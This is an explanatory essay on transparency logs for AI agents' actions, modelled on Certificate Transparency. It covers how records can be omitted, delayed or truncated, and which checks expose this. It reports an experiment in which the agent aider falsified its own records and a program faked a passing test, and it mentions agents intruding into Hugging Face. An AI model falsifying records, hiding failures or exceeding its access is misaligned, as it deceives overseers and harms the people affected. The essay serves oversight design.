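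Privacy is harder to solve. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) notes that FOCIL's committee members take transactions from the public pool, so they can read what they list. An agent's records may contain private emails, passwords or a customer's data. If the company submitted only hashes, list makers and witnesses could not tell whether a record met the log's rules, and readers would depend on the company to provide the text.

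Operators also sometimes have good reasons to refuse a record, such as when it contains stolen personal data that they could never delete from an append-only list. A queued blacklist, as in the rollup model, would let them announce such rules and apply them only to later submissions. A court could still order an operator to keep out a record already in the queue. The operator would then have to disobey the court, break the log's rules or stop the log, and everyone would at least notice if the log stopped.

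An ordered queue outside the operator's control is probably worth these drawbacks for a submitter who wants the record published, and it could start as a fallback for records the operator has refused. It would not help when a developer doesn't want to publish what its agent did, because any deadline starts only after someone puts the record in the queue, and often only the developer has it.

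## Why are records of AI agents easier to leave out than certificates?

A certificate authority (CA) could also withhold a record, but it rarely has a reason to, because a certificate without signed promises from logs is almost useless for a public website. Issuing one doesn't violate Chrome's certificate policy, but Chrome refuses to load the site, which leaves the CA with an unhappy customer.

### Logging as a condition of use

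Browsers apply this rule even when it breaks many websites. In March 2023, according to SSLMate, CAs issued more than 150,000 certificates with invalid promises, and both Chrome and Safari rejected them. In May 2025 the CA GoDaddy submitted certificates to the wrong logs, and Safari rejected those too. However, a copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of logs stops checking for promises, because it might not recognise the newest logs.

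Until 2026, a customer whose certificate did not need to work in browsers could keep it out of the logs. DigiCert let customers opt out, and some did so to hide domain names for branding, privacy or network security reasons. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has largely ended this. Since 15 June 2026, every CA that Chrome trusts has had to log each precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate, and Google may restrict or remove a CA that does not.

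DigiCert's notice to its customers describes the rule as covering finished certificates too, but the policy only recommends logging those, within 24 hours. A CA that issued a certificate without first making a precertificate would therefore seem to ignore only a recommendation. Browsers would still reject the certificate unless the website separately supplied the logs' promises to include it. DigiCert has logged all its public certificates since 1 June and no longer offers an opt-out. Customers who want secrecy can still buy private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default.

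### Actions that take effect anyway

An AI agent's action takes effect whether or not anyone logs it. If a company's agent pays a supplier $50,000 and the log omits the payment, the supplier still has the money.

In Certificate Transparency, the log entry has the same contents as the certificate, so anyone who uses the certificate has to hand over the contents of the log entry. When an AI agent makes a payment, the log entry is a separate description of the payment, and the bank can carry out the payment without seeing the log entry.

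The record of what an AI agent did usually comes from the agent's own side. Figuera observes in *Notarized Agents* (2026) that commercial monitoring products collect their data from inside the agent's process, so the code that misbehaves may also write the record of its misbehaviour. Zhao notes that, by default, there is no independent record to compare with an agent's log. The people affected often have no record of their own either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found several agent projects that kept detailed traces for developers but no equivalent record for the person whose account or transaction had changed. For example, a booking log may record the call that bought a ticket even though nobody showed the traveller the final fare first.

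Most agent actions are routine, and nobody minds logging them. But the actions that outsiders most want to know about are often the ones the developer least wants to publish. For example, a developer could want to leave out the record of an event like the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI has publicly acknowledged. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out that ordinary monitoring software loses records even when nobody is hiding anything, so a developer that did leave something out would have an innocent explanation ready.

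### Who would notice a missing agent record

Imagine a log for agents' records that works like an older certificate log. Its operator signs a promise for each record it accepts and has 24 hours to add the entry. Its customers are companies that use agents. How much evidence an omission leaves depends on who wants the record out:

| What happens | Is there a signed promise? | Who holds it? | Would the holder reveal it? |
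|---|---|---|---|
| The operator drops a record against the customer's will | Only if the operator accepted the record first | The customer | Yes, unless the record is too sensitive |
| The operator and the customer agree to drop a record | They have no need to make one | Nobody, or the customer | No |
| The developer runs the log and drops a record | At most a promise to itself | The developer | No |
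| The operator delays a record until it no longer matters | Usually | The customer | Yes, but the operator may have kept the promise |

An operator might drop one customer's record, against that customer's wishes, to please a bigger customer. Say a buyer's agent records that a seller's agent agreed to a price of $80,000, and the seller provides much of the operator's income. If the operator signed a promise to include the record by a deadline, the buyer can prove the omission once the deadline passes. Without a signed promise, the buyer still knows what happened and wants to tell others. The buyer may hesitate to show outsiders a confidential contract, but if the promise covers only the record's hash, the buyer can prove the omission without revealing the text.

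An operator and a customer who agree to hide a payment need not sign anything, because no browser has to accept the payment. Their agreement therefore leaves even less evidence than collusion over a false certificate, which must carry signed promises for the victim's browser to accept it.

Someone else would have to notice that the record was missing, such as the supplier that received the payment, the bank or an employee. They would need to know that an agent made the payment and that the payment should have been recorded in this log. Even a supplier that downloaded the whole log could not tell that the record was missing if the log contained only hashes or encrypted records.

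A developer that runs its own log can leave out entries without anyone else's help. Much current guidance assumes this arrangement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives developers the job of building an agent's logging and deployers the job of configuring it, so that authorised parties can later reconstruct what the agent did. Both need useful logs to find faults, but no outsider holds a promise from them to record actions that embarrass them.

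Several designs protect records of AI agents against threats other than omission. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a hash tree of agents' actions on the user's own computer. It prevents an agent from rewriting the history, but anyone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. PunkGo also records what agents report having done, without checking that it happened. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents receipts for an AI system's policy decisions, but describes them as local evidence because the design has no public service or witnesses.

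Publishing a summary of the log at regular intervals makes later rewriting detectable, but the developer still decides what goes into the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches, commit a 32-byte summary of each batch to a public blockchain, and link each summary to the one before. A missing batch breaks the link, but if the developer leaves out a single event before closing the batch, nothing in the log reveals it. If a batch holds 100 events and one occurs each second, the developer has up to 100 seconds to see how an action turned out before committing to a record of it. Outside the company, only people the action affected, or an investigator with access to other systems, would be likely to notice the omission.

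Delay is harder to classify as wrongdoing than permanent omission. Suppose that an auditor's agent finds a large hole in a company's accounts and submits the finding at 10:00 on Monday, six hours before shareholders vote on a merger. The operator signs a promise to add the entry and does so at 09:30 on Tuesday. The auditor can show the promise to anyone, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, because the operator added the entry by the promised deadline. When a log is slow to add a false certificate, the damage grows with each hour that the certificate works unnoticed. Here, a delay of six hours does as much harm as a permanent omission, because the shareholders have already voted.

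The auditor could still publish the finding before the vote, together with the promise as evidence of when the operator received it. A company that wants to delay its own bad news can more easily do so by submitting the record after the vote. The operator's deadline starts only then, and the log's timestamps will be accurate. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their design, where the party that keeps the record can delay committing it to the blockchain unless someone watches for irregular gaps. A one-minute limit, like Chrome's for newer certificate logs, would prevent most harmful delays by operators but not delays by submitters.

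### Logs for agents in 2026

The most developed public logs for AI agents record the agents' identities rather than their actions. Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open design that ties each agent to a domain name and a version number. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority that checks who controls the domain, issues the agent's certificates, and writes each registration, renewal and revocation to a transparency log.

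Any organisation may run an authority or a log. *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS* (Rudra, 2026) reports that GoDaddy had the Agent Name Service (ANS) running months before the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, became involved. Every agent in GoDaddy's registry has a log entry. On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that ANS had joined it as a project with 11 supporting organisations. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* says the specifications are still drafts under active development. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that the domain industry also has a commercial interest in running such systems.

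In ANS, the authority hands over an agent's certificates only after writing its registration to the log. But the agents and programs that later deal with a registered agent do not have to check the log. The lowest of the three levels of verification uses only an ordinary website certificate. At the highest level, an agent can supply its own log receipt, but if it does not and the log is unreachable, the other side falls back to weaker checks and records the downgrade. A log operator could therefore avoid some checks by taking the log offline, whereas Chrome would still require the promises of inclusion that come with a certificate.

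Courtney and colleagues aim to add events in a median time of less than 500 milliseconds and to process a batch in less than 5 seconds. These targets do not give anyone a signed deadline for a particular event. An operator that added a million events promptly but held back one revocation for a week would still meet the median target, and during that week the log would show the revoked agent as active. One company may also run both the authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that collusion between the two would defeat some of their protections. Their main safeguard is to publish the log's root hash on an independent ledger, which makes backdating harder but cannot reveal an event that the operator never added.

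Figuera's proposal, Sello, is the closest thing to Certificate Transparency for agents' actions. The service that receives an agent's request, such as an airline's booking system, signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Figuera plans to use Rekor, an existing public log for software signatures, for the first version. Sello sets no deadline for publishing the receipt, and Figuera suggests that the service answer the agent at once and submit the receipt in the background.

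Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero, because services have no reason of their own to issue receipts, even though receipts take little computing or storage. In Figuera's tests, making a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time, and each receipt was smaller than half a kilobyte. Even if Sello were widely adopted, the log's operator could withhold entries. An owner who asks for an agent's receipts might get only 10 out of 20, each with a valid inclusion proof.

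No organisation appears to run a public log of agents' actions that gives submitters a signed deadline for inclusion. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave to future work a cross-vendor standard for agent logs, modelled on Certificate Transparency. Zhang also leaves to future work a public service that would verify records from different organisations. Committing to records is already cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that committing 100,000 events to an inexpensive blockchain costs $2.30.

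### What the EU AI Act requires

A legal duty could make developers keep records that nobody else demands. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to build high-risk systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It does not require anyone to keep a complete record of everything an agent did, publish the log, or deposit it with an outsider.

Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them. It also does not require cryptographic protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. A developer could therefore comply by running its own log and never publishing it. Article 19 of the Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but this helps only if the record exists.

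The duty in Article 12 does not apply yet. According to Zhao, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. These dates come from an amending regulation of July 2026, so Zhang's date of August 2026 is outdated. Many agents may never fall under the duty, because whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

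### Could counterparties demand receipts?

Browsers phased in the logging requirement for certificates. According to DigiCert's notice, Google first required logging in 2015 for Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and extended the requirement to other public certificates in April 2018. Banks, online platforms, insurers and courts could similarly demand that agents' records be logged, starting with records of the riskiest actions.

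Banks are especially well placed to require proof of logging, as browsers do, because they can check for it before making a payment. A bank could refuse any payment above $10,000 from an agent unless the instruction came with an inclusion receipt for a record naming the same payee and amount. The company using the agent would then want the record logged, and would take its business to another operator if the first refused.

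Platforms that carry agents' messages could apply the same check. Zhao recommends a similar control, in which a mail gateway confirms that a person approved an agent's email before delivering it. Some large platforms have shown interest in verifying agents, though not their actions. The Linux Foundation's June 2026 announcement quotes executives from Cloudflare and Salesforce supporting ANS.

Companies that deal with each other through agents have their own reason to want evidence that the other side cannot alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a dispute in which one company's agent delegates a task to another's, the task causes harm, and the companies disagree about who authorised it. Each company could insist on a receipt before its agent does anything. Customers can also press vendors before signing a contract. Zhao advises them to ask who writes each record and whether they, or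 an auditor they appoint, can obtain it.

Insurers and courts usually become involved only after the damage is done, so their influence is weaker. An insurer could refuse to pay for losses caused by an agent unless the relevant records were in a public log. But if the policy would pay $200,000 and the missing record would expose the company to a $5 million lawsuit, the company would do better to forgo the claim. A court can hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it, but only if someone knows enough about what the agent did to sue.

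The demand would also have to come from enough counterparties at once. Chrome could impose its rule because almost every public website needs Chrome to accept its certificate. A single bank that insisted on receipts might lose customers to a competitor, so a large payment network would be in a better position to start. Some companies would still try to avoid the requirement by moving sensitive actions to channels where nobody asks for a receipt, much as DigiCert's customers can use private certificates.

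For payments and contracts between companies, demanding receipts could plausibly do much of what browsers do for certificates. It would work less well for the actions that people most want to hide. A receipt for one payment does not show what else the agent did that day. An agent that deletes its own company's database may not deal with any outsider who could demand a receipt, and the victim of a break-in cannot ask the intruding agent for one.

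## How can a missing agent record be made visible?

When nobody demands a receipt for an agent's action, an auditor can notice a missing record only if its absence conflicts with something else the auditor can see. Numbering the records is the easiest way to create such a conflict.

### Numbered records and the missing end

Suppose an agent's software numbers its records from 1 to 10 and puts the hash of each record into the next one. If someone removes record 7, the numbers jump from 6 to 8, and record 8 contains the hash of a record that is no longer there. The checking program in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions from a separate computer, reports gaps in the numbering and broken hash links as separate faults. The design also lets a company erase old personal data without creating a gap, by deleting the encrypted text, keeping the row with its number and hashes, and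 adding a record of the erasure to the chain.

Removing records 9 and 10 leaves no such trace. Records 1 to 8 are a valid chain, the same one that existed when the agent had taken only eight actions. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening AI agents' genetic designs for biological risks, notes that a chain cut off at any point is still valid. Removing the newest records, known as truncation, suits someone who wants to hide an incident as soon as it happens, because the newest records are then the ones that describe it.

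Bindschaedler and colleagues deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the deletions. It missed the deletion of the last event because no later event contained its hash. Their full recorder detected that deletion too, because it had already sealed the events in batches.

The remedy is to give someone else the latest number and hash. *CATP* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions and keeps evidence of them on the user's own computer, and tests how much this remedy helps. The test log had 600 entries, and an auditor held a checkpoint made at entry 400. The system's own check missed both a cut to 550 entries and a cut to 350. The auditor could detect only the cut to 350, because 350 entries cannot reproduce a checkpoint that covers 400. The 200 entries added after the checkpoint had no protection.

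A checkpoint also exposes a more thorough forgery. A company that controls its own records can remove record 7 of 10, renumber the later ones and recompute all the hashes, which leaves a valid chain of nine. Anyone who holds the hash of the original record 10 can see that the chain has changed.

### Heartbeats

Checkpoints work best on a fixed schedule. A heartbeat is a short signed message that the recorder sends to an outsider at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. It contains the time, the latest record number and the latest hash. Suppose the recorder sends one every minute:

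- 12:00: latest record 10
- 12:01: latest record 10
- 12:02: latest record 14

If the company later produces a log that ends at record 8, the 12:00 heartbeat contradicts it. The 12:01 message reports nothing new, but without it an outsider could not tell a quiet minute from one in which the recorder was off.

The interval between heartbeats limits how many numbered records can disappear unnoticed. An agent that acts once a second produces up to 60 records between heartbeats a minute apart. In *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that work in repeated loops, the software makes a checkpoint in every loop, so only the current loop's records could disappear unnoticed. More frequent heartbeats add little data, since *CATP* prepares less than 200 bytes for an outside witness, however long the log is.

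Someone has to receive the heartbeats and react when one is late or missing. Current software mostly leaves this job to its users. *CATP* prepares checkpoints but has no program for publishing them regularly, and *BioFirewall* can connect to an outside store but does not run the store itself.

A missing heartbeat may also mean only that a network failed. Heartbeats cover only actions that received a number. If the software never records a payment, the next action takes the number the payment should have had, and every heartbeat is still correct.

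### Attempts and outcomes

Some services could record each request twice, once when it arrives and again after they have dealt with it. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes this for AI systems that generate images and text. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it builds on the supply-chain standard by Birkholz and colleagues.

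The draft responds to events of January 2026, when xAI's image generator Grok produced about 4.4 million images in nine days. According to outside analysis, at least 41% were sexualised. xAI said its moderation was working, but nobody outside the company could check this, because a refused request normally leaves no record.

Under the proposal, the service must log an attempt before it begins to assess whether the request is safe. It then logs one outcome that refers to that attempt: a generation, a refusal or an error. An auditor checks that

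attempts = generations + refusals + errors

and that each attempt has exactly one outcome. Suppose that a service receives 1,000 requests in a day, and that one of the images it generates should never have been made:

| What the service does | Attempts logged | Generations + refusals + errors | Do the totals match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything | 1,000 | 940 + 50 + 10 = 1,000 | Yes |
| Omits the outcome | 1,000 | 939 + 50 + 10 = 999 | No |
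| Omits the attempt and the outcome | 999 | 939 + 50 + 10 = 999 | Yes |
| Logs the generation as a refusal | 1,000 | 939 + 51 + 10 = 1,000 | Yes |

Kamimura acknowledges the limit in the third row, writing that the check "cannot detect ATTEMPT events that were never logged". The draft also states that it does not protect against collusion between the AI service and the log's operator. A revised version from October, *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), adds that removing an attempt together with its outcome leaves the totals in balance. To detect the removal, an auditor needs a commitment to the whole set of records, such as the transparency log itself or a batch with a fixed count. This helps only if the service registered the pair before removing it from its files.

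The rule about logging attempts first is meant to make the service commit before it knows a request's outcome. The January version claimed that this "prevents selective logging". In October, Kamimura weakened the claim to say that selective logging becomes detectable among registered attempts. Even this depends on when the attempt is registered. In the draft's worked example, the service waits for the log's receipt before assessing the request. But the January version's recommended limits are one second for an automated decision and 60 seconds for registering a record with the log, so a service could see the result before deciding whether to register the attempt.

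The January version describes a signed receipt for users whose requests the service refused, and they could expose some omissions by looking for those requests in the log. Someone who obtained a forbidden image gets no such receipt and has little reason to come forward. The person shown in the image could hash the file and search for a matching generation, but the October version makes that hash optional, and resaving the image would change the hash.

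### A second writer

Paired records can fail because the same party writes both halves. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the argument about two histories with identical logs that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of one party's own records cannot establish that its agent obeyed the rules, so another party must also keep a record.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four. This shows that a record is missing from the log, but not why. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not decide whether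 the agent broke the rules until another record shows who sent the email.

Misconduct is much easier to prove from a gateway's log than good conduct. One forbidden email in the log contradicts the claim that the agent obeyed, if the evidence shows that the agent sent it. To support the claim, an auditor has to know that every email passed through the gateway and check each one.

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues made the coding agent aider falsify its own record in 28 runs. A log kept outside aider flagged all 28 falsifications, while aider's own hash chain flagged none.

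The outside log in the experiment captured two things any such program must do: call a language model and act on the computer. The researchers placed a relay between the program and the model to copy every request and reply, and they recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The program could not write to the outside log. The auditor's software then compared that log with the program's own record. Anything that appears only in the outside log is an omission, and anything that appears only in the program's record is an invention or an alteration.

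The comparison found all 14 omitted replies and all 14 invented sentences in the aider runs. This was an easy test because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they altered single items in the records of five programs and examined each record without the original. The comparison found 43 of 44 omissions. The researchers then fixed every rule before running further tests with another company's model, and the comparison found 29 of 30.

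In the harder test, the comparison also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had a single cause, and only one remained after the researchers extended their list of exceptions. The runs with fixed rules are better evidence because nobody could adjust the exceptions afterwards. In those runs, the comparison flagged no inventions in 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, all tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

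Reading the record more carefully is no substitute for a second one. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether aider's records were faithful accounts:

| Reader | Records with a reply left out that it called unfaithful | Honest records that it called unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

DeepSeek's model rated honest records untrustworthy more often than incomplete ones. When an entry is left out, the record contains nothing about it that a reader could find suspicious.

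### What the second log misses

The researchers also built a case of tampering that a copy of the model's messages cannot expose. A program changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the relay copied the false result. The process log still contained the test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the program hid a failure and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs.

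The process log records a process's exit code but not what the process printed, which is too little detail for some events. The last output of a run never goes back to the model, so a program could change that output and the comparison would not reveal the change. Anything the program does outside both recording points goes unrecorded. In the runs with fixed rules, the researchers blocked every other network route, and no outside connection succeeded. A company that runs agents on ordinary office computers could not easily block those routes.

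This check depends most on who runs the second log. In the experiment, the operator of the test environment ran it, and the researchers assumed that operator was honest. A company that wants to hide what its agent did could falsify both records. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls. Every copy matched the second log exactly, and the comparison gave the same results when the copies were used in place of the log. An auditor with access to such copies would not have to trust the company's log of model messages. The copies don't provide this safeguard when the company is also the model provider, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

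### No permission without a record

*No Decision Without a Record* tests a gateway that blocks an action until it has saved a record of permitting it. Animesh Shaw, who built the system, gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. If a gateway returns "allow" and its database then crashes and loses the last few seconds of data, the customer has the money but the record is gone. The remaining hash chain still verifies because the crash removed entries only from its end.

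The gateway avoids this by working in a strict order:

1. The agent's software asks permission for an action.
2. The gateway checks the request against the company's rules.
3. It adds its decision to a hash chain and waits until the database has written the decision to disk.
4. Only then does it answer.

If anything fails before the answer, the gateway returns an error instead of a decision. If the agent's software is set to "fail closed", the action then does not run. If it is set to "fail open", the action runs, and the software notes locally that it ran without a decision.

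Shaw tested the design in 70 runs, most of them with one of 13 faults, such as a crashed database, a cut network or a full disk. Test programs sent 155,946 requests and kept their own list of the answers. They received 125,112 decisions, all of which were in the chain. For comparison, Shaw set the database to confirm records before writing them to disk, and crashed it five times. Seven decisions that the test programs had received were missing from the chain, but the chain still passed verification each time. This comparison shows that the test could detect losses, which makes the absence of losses in the main runs more convincing.

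In a separate test with 17,810 actions, no action set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission. Shaw wrote both the gateway and the program that checked it, and ran everything on one laptop, so the result needs independent replication.

The delay was small at 20 decisions a second, with half of the answers arriving within 28 milliseconds. Saving the record took about 13 milliseconds, or 45% of the server's time. Volume is the tighter limit, because each customer's records form a single chain and the gateway adds to it one record at a time. One customer could get about 58 decisions a second before delays became long. That is about five million a day if evenly spread, which is plenty for payments but could be too few for a large group of agents that need permission for every step.

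Distance makes this limit much stricter. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange between the gateway and its database, the gateway delivered about one decision a second instead of 30. Waiting for a public log would have a similar effect, because a receipt from a Sunlight log takes about 0.7 seconds. A gateway that handled one record at a time would deliver fewer than two decisions a second. To go faster, it would have to batch its records, as Sunlight does. Shaw suggests a related change for the database but has not measured its effect.

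This gateway comes closer than the other methods to the browser's rule for certificates, because an action without a record does not go ahead. It still leaves several gaps:

- An agent that can reach its tools without asking the gateway leaves no record.
- The system's default setting is to fail open, so a company has to choose the strict setting.
- The operator can delete the newest records before a signed checkpoint covers them. In Shaw's exported records, several hundred could be unprotected at a time.
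- The chain lists permissions, not actions. In the main test, 287 requests had a recorded decision but never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived too late for the agent's software to use.

An auditor who finds a permission in the chain therefore cannot conclude that the refund took place. The auditor needs a record of what happened afterwards to confirm the refund.

### Deciding which records are due

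To notice that a later record is missing, an auditor has to know it should exist. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the parties write down in advance which records each kind of action must produce, who must supply them and by when. The proposal is a theoretical model with invented examples, and nobody has tested it on a real system.

In the paper's main example, a program disables an account in an online service, and seven records are due. Times are in units on a common clock. The program sends its request at time 7. The last record, the service's confirmation of the final result, is due at time 30.

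| Time of audit | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Six of the seven records | Incomplete |
| 41 | All seven, the last of which arrived at time 40 | Complete, but the deadline was missed |

The confirmation is dated 25 but still counts as late, because only the auditor's own record of when it arrived matters. The sender therefore gains nothing by backdating it. The rule resembles a certificate log's deadline, except that the time is counted from when the action happens, not from when an operator signs a promise.

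Which records are due depends on what happened. If the program's controller refuses the request, only four records are due, and the absence of a final result is normal. A dishonest company could try to pass off a completed action as a refused one by withholding the later records. Wu and colleagues therefore require an auditor to have positive evidence of a refusal, such as a record of it, rather than infer one from missing records.

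The third possible verdict is "unknown". It applies when an auditor has not found a record but has searched only some of the places where it might be. It also applies to whether the records of all attempts are complete, unless the auditor has a reliable list of attempts. Without one, the auditor cannot tell from the seven records of a known attempt whether there was a second attempt that nobody mentioned.

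A company that writes its own list of required records can leave out the revealing ones, and an auditor will still find the records complete. To prevent this, the people who rely on the records, or a regulator, would have to write the list or at least approve it.

### Hiding one payment

The methods are much stronger together. Imagine that a company's agent pays a supplier $50,000 and that the company wants nobody else to know. Its bank runs a gateway for payments by agents, and an outside organisation acts as monitor:

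1. The agent asks the gateway to make the payment. The gateway gives the request the number 4,812 and writes a record with the payee and the amount.
2. The gateway submits the record to a public log and waits for an inclusion receipt.
3. It checks the receipt against a tree head that witnesses have countersigned, and only then pays.
4. Every hour, the gateway sends the monitor a heartbeat with its latest number.
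5. By noon the next day, the supplier sends the monitor a signed list of the payments it has received from agents.
6. The monitor downloads the log. It checks that every number up to the latest has a readable entry, and that every payment on the supplier's list appears in the log.

The gateway's numbers give the monitor the list of attempts that Wu and colleagues require, and the supplier's list shows which permissions led to a payment. Assume for now that the agent cannot pay in any other way and that anyone can read the log's entries. The company then needs help, and most choices of accomplice fail:

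| Who colludes | What exposes the payment |
|---|---|
| The company alone | The gateway will not pay until the record is in the log |
| The company and the log's operator | The operator can withhold the entry's text, but the monitor sees that number 4,812 is missing |
| The company and the supplier | The bank's record is in the log |
| The company and the bank | The supplier's list contains a payment that is not in the log |
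| The company, the bank and the supplier | Nothing |

The smallest group that can hide the payment completely is therefore the company, its bank and the supplier. The bank pays without giving the request a number or writing a record, and the supplier leaves the payment off its list. Even an honest log operator and monitor will notice nothing. If the company recruited the operator and the monitor instead, anyone else who downloaded the log would still find an entry without a text.

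Needing three parties may give less protection than it seems to. The supplier received the money, and if the payment was a bribe, it has a reason to keep quiet. If the company secretly owns the supplier, they are effectively one party. Protection then depends mainly on the bank, which has less reason to help hide the payment because it could lose its licence and has many other customers.

Confidentiality weakens the arrangement further. Few companies would publish every payment, so the log would probably hold encrypted entries that only the monitor could read. The company and the monitor could then collude to hide the payment, even if the bank, the supplier and the log's operator all did their jobs. Giving the key to a second monitor, such as the company's auditor or a regulator, would make this harder.

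The hardest assumption to guarantee is that the agent has no other way to pay. If the company opens an account at a bank that does not ask for receipts, a payment from that account never reaches the gateway, so it gets no number. The company can then hide the payment as long as the supplier does not disclose it.
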